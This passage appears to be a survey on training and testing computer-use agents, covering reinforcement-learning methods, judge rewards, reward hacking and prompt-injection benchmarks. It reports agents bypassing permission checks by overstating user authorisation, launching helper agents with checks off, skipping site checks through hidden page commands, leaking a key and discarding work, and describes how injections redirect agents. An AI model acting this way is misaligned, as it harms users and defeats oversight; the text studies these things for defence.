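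Either way, the attempts need to vary. Researchers measure the variety of a model's choices as entropy, and a model whose entropy collapses keeps repeating the same few behaviours. *OS-Helix* describes how an agent called ComputerRL alternates RL with SFT to prevent this. Entropy can also rise during training, as UI-TARS-2's often did on websites and games.

### Correct steps in failed attempts

All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Chen, Liu and colleagues object in *STEP* that this penalises correct actions in attempts that later fail. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and in one of the failed attempts the agent opens the right workbook but types 200 in the wrong cell. Both actions get an advantage of −0.58.

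Comparing attempts within the group corrects some of this. If all 16 attempts open the workbook in the same way, the increases and decreases in that action's probability roughly cancel out (4 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58 ≈ 0). If the agent selects C5 in all four successes but only four of the failures, the total is 4 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ +4.6, so selecting C5 becomes more likely. On a long task, though, attempts soon diverge, and when an action occurs only once in the group, no other attempt can offset an undeserved penalty.

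Differences in the length of attempts can cause another distortion. Suppose the four successes take 10 steps each and the 12 failures take 50. If training treats every step as a separate example, the successes contribute 40 × 1.73 ≈ 69 and the failures 600 × 0.58 ≈ 346, so penalties outweigh rewards by five to one. EvoCUA-1.5's algorithm, Step-Level Policy Optimization, preserves the balance between attempts after splitting them into steps. Qwen-CUA's objective divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens the model generated in it.

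### SAPO: a soft limit on outdated evidence

Qwen-CUA trains on some servers while others generate new attempts, so the model may have changed by the time a slow attempt finishes. The team allows a lag of at most four training steps. For each token, the algorithm compares the new model's probability with that of the model that made the attempt:

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

If a token's probability has gone from 0.2 to 0.4, ρ is 2. When ρ is far from 1, the old attempt is a less reliable guide to how the current model should change. PPO therefore uses clipping, which stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once ρ has passed a fixed limit in that direction.

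*Qwen-CUA* uses Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), which fades the update out gradually. It passes ρ through the gate

f(ρ) = (4 / τ) × s(τ(ρ − 1)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and maximises the average over attempts of

(1 / |Mᵢ|) × Σ f(ρ) × Aᵢ

where Mᵢ is the set of tokens that the model wrote in attempt i, and the sum runs over those tokens. The slope of the gate determines how much of the ordinary, unclipped update remains:

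w = 4p(1 − p), where p = s(τ(ρ − 1))

With τ = 1, the setting for positive advantages, this gives:

| ρ | Share of the ordinary update that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 7% |

For negative advantages, τ is 1.05, which makes the update fade slightly faster. Making one token less likely raises the probability of many others at once, and the Qwen team considers this more destabilising than making a token more likely. The team says the asymmetry was important, although it is small at these settings. At ρ = 3, 39% of the update remains, compared with 42% for positive advantages.

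### Cutting a long attempt into slices

An attempt with many screenshots may not fit into the model's context during training. If training used only the beginning, the model would get no feedback on later actions, such as checking the result and saving the file.

The Qwen team therefore cuts each long attempt into slices of at most 144,000 tokens, moving forward ten turns at a time until the slices cover the whole attempt. Each slice begins with the task, and placeholders replace the older screenshots, as they do when the agent is working.

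Each slice receives the full final reward. If an attempt succeeds with an advantage of +1.73, both the slice in which the agent opens the files and the slice in which it saves them get +1.73. Only the reasoning and actions the model wrote in the active part of a slice count towards the update. The screenshots, instructions and user's messages provide context.

Slicing lets the model learn from every stage of a long attempt, but it doesn't identify the step that caused a success or failure. A slice of careful work still gets a negative advantage if the agent ruins the file 40 turns later.

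### Qwen-CUA's five-day run

The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks with programmed checks. Some train the agent to use a particular program, and others require it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The team built long workflows in phases, each ending in a checkable state from which the next could start. This let the team test each phase separately and still train the agent on the whole workflow.

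Before RL, the SFT model attempted each candidate task eight times. The team kept the tasks that it solved between one and seven times, since the others were likely to produce groups with identical scores. Eight trials give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on a task. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of passing this filter, and about 44% of its groups of 16 would contain no success.

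The main settings for the final run were:

| Part of the run | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks per update | 128 |
| Attempts per task | Up to 20 sampled, first 16 valid ones kept |
| Limit per attempt | 100 turns |
| Updates | 1,000 |
| Processors | 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, half for training and half for generating attempts |
| Computers in use at once | Up to 2,000 |
| Duration | About five days, or 61,440 GPU-hours |

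This works out at up to 2,048 scored attempts per update, about two million over the run, and one update roughly every seven minutes.

The smoothed score on the training tasks dipped to about 0.49 early on and then rose to about 0.64. On held-out tasks, the score rose from 0.734 before RL to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The team kept the version from update 800 because it scored highest on those same held-out tasks, so the gain to 0.770 may be slightly overstated.

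### From Qwen3.7 to Qwen-CUA

The complete training recipe produced much larger gains over the earlier Qwen3.7 than that final run alone. All these tests allowed only screenshots, mouse and keyboard:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial completion | 22.5% | 48.4% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 35.5% | 64.5% |
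| WebArena (websites) | 46.2% | 64.2% |
| CUA-World (more than 200 applications) | 33.1% | 46.3% |
| MacAgentBench (Mac applications) | 57.1% | 69.2% |

Qwen3.7's binary score on OSWorld 2.0 means that it finished only about three workflows. The improvement on several unrelated benchmarks is good evidence that the recipe as a whole works.

These gains can't be credited to RL alone. Qwen-CUA also had new demonstrations from people and stronger models, several rounds of refreshed SFT data and a longer visual history. The Qwen team ran Qwen3.7 without its thinking mode for the results it reproduced itself, which may have lowered some of the older model's scores. The cleanest measure of RL's direct effect is the 3.6-point gain on held-out tasks in the last round. This may understate RL's total contribution, because RL in earlier rounds also helped show which data to collect next.

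### Tasks that come with their own checks

A program that checks the final state takes little compute to run, but writing it is laborious because someone has to prepare the starting files, define success and anticipate other correct answers.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) automates this with coding agents. They produce the instruction, the starting environment and the reward function together from a description of a topic, and the system verifies that the three fit. For the supplies workbook, the instruction might ask for the June total when the file has no June column, or the reward function might check the wrong cell, such as B5.

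Real websites are hard to use for this training, partly because researchers can't inspect or reset their databases. CUA-Gym therefore includes synthetic web applications that researchers can reset and reuse for new tasks. The Qwen team built similar copies of popular services. A program can load an order into a synthetic shop, let the agent cancel it, inspect the shop's data and restore the original state. But an agent trained only on such copies may not encounter the delays, pop-ups and odd layouts of real sites, so the Qwen team also used a wide range of real desktop software.

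### A vision-language model as judge

For tasks with no programmed check, developers can use a VLM to judge whether the agent succeeded. UI-TARS-2 judged its own attempts at general website tasks this way, using the complete text history and the last five screenshots.

ByteDance tested this judge on 300 attempts that people had labelled. It got an F1 score of 83.8, which combines the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded with the share of successful attempts that it accepted. It still accepted a relatively large number of failed attempts. The team argues that training worked anyway because a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, and a mistaken reward reinforces them. That is plausible, but such a reward also reinforces the step that caused the failure.

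In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (June 2026), Sumyk and Kosovan tried to correct for such mistakes. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their own 7,560 tasks to measure how often the judge was wrong, then trained UI-TARS agents with PPO on the rest and on tasks from three other datasets.

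Let r be the true result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let j be the judge's verdict. Let m be the share of successes that the judge misses and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The average verdict is then 1 − m for a success and f for a failure, which a single formula can express:

E[j | r] = f + (1 − m − f) × r

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (j − f) / (1 − m − f)

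This works only if 1 − m − f is above zero, meaning that the judge accepts successes more often than failures.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Then m = 0.1, f = 0.2, and the denominator is 0.7. An accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 1.143, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ −0.286. The averages come out right:

- for real successes, 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1;
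- for real failures, 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0.

Sumyk and Kosovan report these success rates, with a separate model for each operating system:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| RL with the judge's raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| RL with corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards raised scores by an average of 12.6 points over no further training and 5.1 points over raw verdicts. When one model was used for all three systems, the advantage over raw verdicts was only 1.6 points.

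Training on the judge's raw verdicts raised the OSWorld score by 13.5 points, even though on Linux the judge rejected about 52% of real successes and accepted about 25% of failures.

It is less clear why the correction helped. It only shifts and rescales the judge's verdicts, which, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge, in theory does not change the direction in which policy-gradient methods push the model. It can change the size and stability of the updates with PPO, but it would do almost nothing with group-relative advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. The study gives only one score for each set-up, so chance may also explain part of the 5.1 points.

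The correction also assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of all failures, but always accepts a workbook with any plausible number in C5. An agent that types 198 would earn the full reward every time, and the average error rate wouldn't show it. RL makes this worse because it trains the agent towards whatever the judge accepts. Sumyk and Kosovan note that the error rates may change as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task.

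### Rewards earned without doing the task

When an agent earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking. Programmed checks are vulnerable to it too. If a check looks only for 200 in cell C5, an agent that enters 200 there but also overwrites the item names gets full credit.

An agent can also exploit impossible tasks, because giving up immediately earns full reward on them. If training includes too many, the agent could learn to give up habitually, which may be one reason EvoCUA-1.5 controls their number.

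Qwen-CUA's selection rule removes some broken checks as a side effect. A check that rejects everything gives zero successes in eight trials and one that accepts everything gives eight, so the rule drops both. But the rule would keep a task with a loophole that the agent finds once in eight attempts, and RL would then teach the agent to use the loophole more often.

Auditing an evaluator means testing it on results whose correct score people already know. For the supplies workbook, the evaluator should reject the untouched file, a total of 198 and a file with damaged item names. It should accept both a typed 200 and a SUM formula, unless the instruction asks for one of them. An evaluator that wrongly rejects the formula would train the agent to avoid a valid method.

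The Qwen team audits its tasks against reference results and agents' attempts, and removes tasks that are ambiguous, unintentionally impossible or weakly checked. ByteDance inspected UI-TARS-2's rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking, though such inspections can miss rare loopholes. Widely used evaluators can also have many faults, as XLANG Lab found when it repaired OSWorld.

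## Untrusted text, side effects and asking the user

The evaluators used in training mostly check whether the requested result is present. On a real computer, it also matters whose instructions the agent followed and what else it changed.

In the supplies example, the June figure for tape, 18, was in an email from the supplier, and the agent should use it. If the same email asks for last year's invoices, the agent shouldn't send them, because the supplier has no authority over the user's files. But the user's request and the email reach the language model as tokens in one sequence, and the tokens don't reliably show who wrote the words or what that person is entitled to decide. The harness does mark which part of the prompt is the user's, and developers train models to give that part priority, which makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

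An agent can't ignore every instruction on the screen either. In one task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the user wants a purchase order filled in according to rules that a manager posts in a team chat, and the manager changes the rules while the agent is working. The agent has to follow the manager's messages to succeed, and it is right to do so because the user pointed to them.

### Injection, misreading and misuse

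Indirect prompt injection means that someone plants instructions in content an agent will read while working for someone else, in order to redirect the agent. It differs from two other ways an agent can do harm:

| | The user's request | The text on the screen | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Harmless | Planted to redirect the agent | The agent follows the planted text |
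| Honest misreading | Harmless | Ordinary | The agent reads 18 as 16 and enters 198 |
| Misuse | Harmful | Anything | The agent does what the user asked |

Better perception helps an agent avoid misreading the screen, but it doesn't protect against injection, since the agent may read the planted text perfectly. Refusing harmful requests doesn't protect against injection either, because the user's request is harmless. Anthropic tests misuse and injection separately, and reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

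### How RedTeamCUA works

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against injection in an environment that combines an OSWorld desktop with private copies of three web services: the file-sharing site ownCloud, the chat program Rocket.Chat and a forum modelled on Reddit. The user asks for something ordinary, such as help installing a program, and the agent has to look up the instructions online. The attacker can only post text where any visitor could, for example in a forum comment, and can't change the user's request, the model or the harness.

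The team paired each of 9 ordinary goals with each of 24 harmful ones, such as leaking local files, deleting data or stopping a service. It wrote each pair in four versions, with a vague or a detailed user request and with the attack in plain language or in code, which gives 9 × 24 × 4 = 864 tests. A script checks whether the harm occurred, and a language model judges whether the agent tried to cause it. Most tests start with the planted text already on the screen, so that failing to find the page doesn't count as resisting the attack.

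In 2025, GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92.5% of tests and achieved it in 66.2%. On the forum, it tried to leak files in 88% of the relevant tests but never succeeded.

Liao and colleagues also ran newer agents from the normal starting point on the 50 tasks where earlier attacks had worked most often. Attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83% of the time against the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the planted text 15 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.5. The rate fell back to 50% with Claude Opus 4.6, this time because the model identified the injection in the other 25 tasks.

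### Task success and attack success together

An attack rate therefore means little without the rate at which the agent completes ordinary work. *Qwen-CUA* gives both for four models from 2026. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed and the second is the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Overall | ownCloud | Rocket.Chat | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
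| Qwen3.7 | 70.5 / 36.6 | 93.1 / 50.3 | 28.8 / 24.7 | 89.6 / 34.7 |
| Qwen-CUA | 74.0 / 16.4 | 94.8 / 27.1 | 32.6 / 7.6 | 94.4 / 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 / 15.6 | 100.0 / 37.2 | 31.2 / 4.2 | 95.8 / 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 / 0.7 | 97.9 / 0.7 | 48.3 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 1.4 |

Every model had its lowest attack rate on Rocket.Chat, which had been the most dangerous of the three services in the 2025 tests. The low rates may reflect the models' limited ability rather than safety, since these models completed fewer than half of their ordinary tasks there. The Qwen team warns that an agent that can't operate a chat program may also fail to carry out an attack through it.

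A crude correction is to divide the attack success rate by the task completion rate. For Qwen-CUA this gives about 23% on Rocket.Chat, 15% on the forum and 29% on ownCloud, so Rocket.Chat no longer stands out. This assumes that attacks are as hard to carry out as ordinary tasks, which is doubtful. Lower competence can't explain the improvement from Qwen3.7 to Qwen-CUA, though, because Qwen-CUA completed slightly more ordinary tasks on Rocket.Chat, and attacks succeeded about a third as often.

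Opus 4.8 has the most convincing result, because it completed nearly all the ordinary tasks on ownCloud and the forum while almost no attacks worked. Against GPT-5.5, 15.6% of attacks succeeded overall, but the rate was more than a third on ownCloud and about one in 18 on the forum.

### Later models and less obvious attacks

Results for newer models suggest that resistance depends heavily on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) tested agents that call software tools rather than operate a screen, and counted only the cases where the agent reached the planted text. On the AgentDojo test set, attacks with a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. When the planted goal was close to the user's task but would make the result wrong, the rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4%. With three tries, they rose to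 32.4% and 7.5%.

This case is harder for any agent whose job includes reading instructions. For example, a planted note saying that last month's total belongs in a different cell looks like a detail the agent was supposed to look up. When the nearby goal was openly harmful, attacks succeeded much less often, at rates of 2.1% and 1.4% on a single try.

*INFUSE* (2026), another October benchmark, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised across the models it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but the paper warns against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. The Rocket.Chat result had the same problem for a different reason.

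Good results on a desktop may not carry over to other equipment. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robot arms. In every setting, including with GPT-6 models, 82% to 91% of indirect injections succeeded, and none of the agents asked for confirmation before acting.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can cause harm while doing what the user asked. OSWorld 2.0 adds eight checks for side effects to some of its tasks, separate from the task score. Four detect leaked passwords or keys, a disk filled with leftover files, damaged documents and stray background processes. The other four detect weakened security, such as a user account with new administrator rights.

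In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and publish the code on GitLab. Early on it displayed a file of credentials, described them as "not relevant" and carried on. It later opened `run.py`, which contained a secret key for an online service, and used the file only to work out how the program ran. At step 391 it looked at the published project, saw `run.py` in the list and took this as confirmation that the upload had worked. It received full marks for the task. (The key was a fake that the team had planted.)

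In another task, an agent mixing audio noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free. It downloaded 372 MB of sound files anyway, and the disk filled up. These are individual cases and don't show how often such things happen.

The team found that in about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent went around the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing a program to close. On a hotel site where a moving pop-up got in the way, GPT-5.5 searched the page's code for internal commands and used the user's logged-in session to open the checkout directly. It reached the right page and got full marks, though such shortcuts can skip a site's own checks.

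### Actions that are hard to take back

Some actions, such as payments, are hard to reverse because their effects extend beyond the computer. Once the key is on GitLab, deleting the file doesn't remove copies that other people have made, so the owner has to cancel the key. Other actions destroy the only copy of something, as when an agent saves over a file that has no backup.

A screenshot often leaves out facts that determine what an action will do. Clicking Save on Supplies.xlsx looks the same whether or not the folder keeps old versions. A Send button looks the same whether the message goes to one person or to a mailing list of 4,000 behind a short name. Wu and Yang argue that researchers should treat web, phone and desktop agents as distinct settings because they differ in how much they depend on such hidden state and in the side effects they risk.

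Hidden state is only part of the explanation, however, because the credentials and the free disk space both appeared in what the agent had read. Sometimes an agent even gets a confirmation prompt and proceeds anyway. While working on a presentation, GPT-5.5 forcibly closed LibreOffice five times, and the program then offered to recover the document. The agent clicked Discard, then confirmed the choice in a second dialog. *Affora* (2026), a study of interfaces for agents, found that extra confirmation steps made agents' work longer, but it didn't measure whether they prevented harm.

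### When to ask, and what

Asking the user is a separate skill. The agent has to recognise when something is missing or risky, stop before the consequential step, and ask a question the user can answer. Qwen-CUA has a `call_user` action for this.

In an OSWorld 2.0 task about a student visa, an agent completed nine questionnaires and stopped before the final signature. The bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. The agent summarised its work, pointed out the $6,000 gap and asked for an updated certificate. The user supplied one, but it was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the first. The agent raised this too. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence.

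A simple calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the next action is wrong, L the cost of the mistake, d the chance that the user would catch it if asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an email has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take 300 minutes to sort out. If the user would catch the mistake 90% of the time when asked, asking saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 5.4 minutes on average and takes perhaps one minute. If the possible mistake is a number in the wrong cell, which takes half a minute to fix, asking saves about half a second with the same probabilities.

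The calculation also shows why agents should not ask too often. If the user has approved 40 requests that morning and now catches only one mistake in ten, asking about the email saves only 0.6 minutes and is no longer worth it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore gives agents a limited budget of the user's attention and compares them by how many questions they ask and how burdensome those questions are.

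To train this skill, the Qwen team uses tasks with missing information and a simulated user, a program that has a limited set of facts about the task and responds only when the agent asks. The reward depends on the final state of the computer, so a question helps only if the answer leads to a correct result. But this kind of reward doesn't directly penalize needless questions, so it is better for training an agent to ask than for training it to hold back.

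OSWorld 2.0 uses the same arrangement for testing. People checked the simulated user's replies at 20 points in each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable. On the six tasks labelled Proactive Interaction, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 43.1. With so few tasks, a difference of about 53 points on one of them would account for the whole gap. The scores also measure partial completion of the entire task, including work that doesn't involve asking the user.

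The other reason for an agent to pause is to get the user's confirmation. The Qwen team built an internal Chrome extension and shows it buying a cloud server. The agent waited for approval of its purchase plan, asked again before changing the server's configuration, and paused before a risky disk expansion. In between, it compared prices and chose an option without asking. This is a sensible way to divide decisions between user and agent, though it comes from a single demonstration.

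### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

A developer can write "ask before buying anything" in the prompt, or program the harness to block each purchase until the user approves it. The prompt rule can cover cases that nobody listed, but the model reads it in the same sequence as the attacker's text, which can lead the model to ignore it. The harness rule still applies when that happens.

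The closest evidence comes from older agents. Liao and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to watch for injections and keep to the user's instruction. On the 50 high-risk tasks, about half of the attacks still succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator, OpenAI's 2025 agent, when all of Operator's built-in checks were approved. Across all 864 tests, attacks on Operator succeeded 30.9% of the time when a person approved everything, and 7.6% of the time when the person stopped the agent at its safety warnings and at requests to approve a harmful step.

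Operator's checks also depended on software judging what was dangerous, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of rule. When the team ran the 50 tasks from the normal starting point, Operator's injection detector stopped 30 attacks and its requests for permission stopped three. Detection is also hard to add from outside. The best separate detector the team tested found only 30% of the injections.

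Harness rules are also limited because a click's coordinates don't identify what is being clicked. A `left_click` at (640, 410) could land on a Pay button or an empty part of the page. The harness can look up the element in the accessibility tree, but only if the developer has labelled it. Rules work better on events an ordinary program can recognise without interpreting the screen. Whatever the model had decided, scanning for keys before every upload would probably have caught the key in `run.py`, and a limit on downloads would have left some disk space free.

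The agent must also be unable to bypass such rules. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, notes that resistance to indirect injection has improved. It also describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish tasks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In under 0.01% of cases, the model started helper agents with the permission checks turned off.

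## What still stops agents on long tasks

By August 2026 the best agents had little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and a framework called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2% with code also allowed. But when OSWorld 2.0 came out in June, the best agent XLANG Lab tested finished only 20.6% of the tasks. That agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 83% on OSWorld-Verified.

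The median task takes a person about two minutes in the older benchmark and 1.6 hours in the newer one. This difference in length explains only part of the drop.

### How XLANG Lab built the long tasks

XLANG Lab wanted the later steps of its long tasks to depend on earlier ones, which they seldom do when a long task is made by joining short ones. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each program from tutorials and documentation, then drafted workflows from online discussions and their own work. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, a language model's proposals tended to combine unrelated operations, so the team used them only as a source of ideas.

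In the expenses task, for example, the agent reads a guide to the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

To keep such tasks repeatable, the team runs its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. A task involves 2.44 programs or services on average, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld.

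Ordinary programs score most of the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task. Language models judge things like whether an email suits its context, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Before release, two people independently completed each task. The team also looked for wrong results that could earn credit, such as a driving route when the user asked for a walking route.

### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

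These are some of the June 2026 results, with a limit of 500 turns:

| Model | Actions per turn | Binary completion | Partial completion | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 71,000 |
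| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 29,000 |

Opus 4.8 finished about 22 of the 108 tasks and earned an average of 43% of the available credit on the others. In many attempts, it made progress but got something wrong or left something out.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus finished five or six more tasks and wrote four times as much text. Finishing a task seems to take a lot of extra work that adds little partial credit, though the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

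Agents finished a smaller share of longer tasks. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the team's breakdown finished more than 10%, and beyond 163 minutes none finished any. The groups are small, so the zero doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the last group held 15 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would still finish none of them about a fifth of the time.

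Short tasks were often hard too. *OSWorld 2.0* rated a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% partial credit on it, and easy if they averaged more than 70%. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents and 11.1% were easy. These percentages match 4/9 and 1/9, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks. The paper contrasts this result with earlier research on software engineering, which found that an agent's success depends mainly on how long the work takes a person.

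### Ten kinds of difficulty

The team tagged each task with the difficulties it contains. A task has 2.7 tags on average:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Matching receipts to bank charges |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Rebuilding a bracket from an engineering drawing |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Finding an employee's details in an old report |
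| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keeping track of many purchase requests |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Deciding which of two contradictory messages applies |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Editing a video |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Applying a written guide to a claim form |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Revising the work after a new email |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Closing a pop-up that keeps moving |
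| Proactive interaction | 6 | Asking the user for missing evidence |

A low score on tasks tagged with a difficulty doesn't mean that the difficulty caused the failures. For example, an agent may fail a tutorial task before it needs the tutorial. The team therefore examined attempts by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and recorded whether the agent handled each difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it.

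By this measure, agents were weakest at inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and keeping up with changes. All four require the agent to maintain an accurate picture of something the current screen doesn't show.

The difficulties are harder to tell apart by the ordinary scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned between 45% and 47% partial credit on tasks with a changing environment, while Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision. Hidden state may be the most common obstacle, but visual work was at least as hard for Opus 4.7.

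GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed the purchase-order task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked in the visible spreadsheet and left that row intact, but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

The team also sorted the agents' activity into categories. Interpreting the screen took 15.5% of it and checking results took 9.8%, while recovering from errors and repairing them took less than 7% for every model. The low share for repair could simply mean that the agents made few errors, but it is more worrying given that in some attempts an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

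### Scores since June

Most newer results for OSWorld 2.0 give partial completion, so the June figure to compare them with is 54.8%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) combines official results with scores from other sources. It was current to 3 September and includes these results for a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Partial completion | Tool setting | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Not stated | Probably used modified tasks and grading |
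| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not stated | Covers only the offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not stated | – |
| Navigator n2 | 65.2% | Several actions per turn | Yutori's own model and test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | Several actions per turn | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | Several actions per turn | – |

The warning about Fable 5.1 comes from OpenAI, which says in a footnote to its Astra announcement that Anthropic's system card for the model used modified tasks and grading. The choice of tasks can also shift a score by a few points. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the offline tasks, 3 points more than the tracker does.

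Readers can't tell from the phrase "several actions per turn" how much of the work went through the visible interface. In XLANG Lab's own tests, agents worked from screenshots, but 24.7% of their actions were terminal commands.

The OpenGCUA tests in October 2026 provide the most useful recent binary scores. Leading agents have clearly improved since June, but Astra left 44 of the 82 offline workflows incomplete, even with programs and a shell.

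It has also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### OSWorld-Pro: errors inside an attempt

*OSWorld-Pro*, which Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published in September 2026, tracks an agent's attempt at a task subgoal by subgoal. Its tasks average about nine subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the whole attempt and identifies which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

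The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoal outcomes, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much less reliable on whether a single step made progress, with an F1 score of 74.7 against 94.1 for a person. The first three columns of figures below are therefore rougher than the last two:

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard actions | Subgoals completed | Tasks with every subgoal completed |
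|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 89.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 52.5% | 28.9% |

The last two columns leave out subgoals that were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist.

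The NVIDIA team contrasts Opus 5's 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro with its 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of longer tasks. OSWorld-Pro also includes rarer programs and unfamiliar versions of Linux. MiniMax M3 did much worse on the unfamiliar desktops, completing 10.1% of those tasks compared with 40.2% of the tasks built around rarer programs. Opus 5 scored 74.7% on the unfamiliar desktops and 81.2% on the rarer programs.

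Even strong models still have trouble with dragging, but clicking is a serious problem only for some of the weaker ones. MiniMax M3, for instance, repeatedly missed the button that closes a window.

Agents can also waste steps on subgoals that can't be done. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, compared with 39.8 for Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. In one attempt, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

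The models also differ in how much of a task they leave undone when they fail. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed about a quarter of the tasks. If failed tasks have about as many subgoals as the others, Opus 5 missed about 59% of the subgoals in its failed tasks, compared with about 27% for Sol.

### What 99% reliability per step would mean

A popular explanation for failures on long tasks is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is

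P(success) = rⁿ

An OSWorld task takes about 30 steps, and Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. With r = 0.99, the formula gives

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04

An agent that is 99% reliable per step would therefore finish about 74% of the short tasks and 4% of the long ones.

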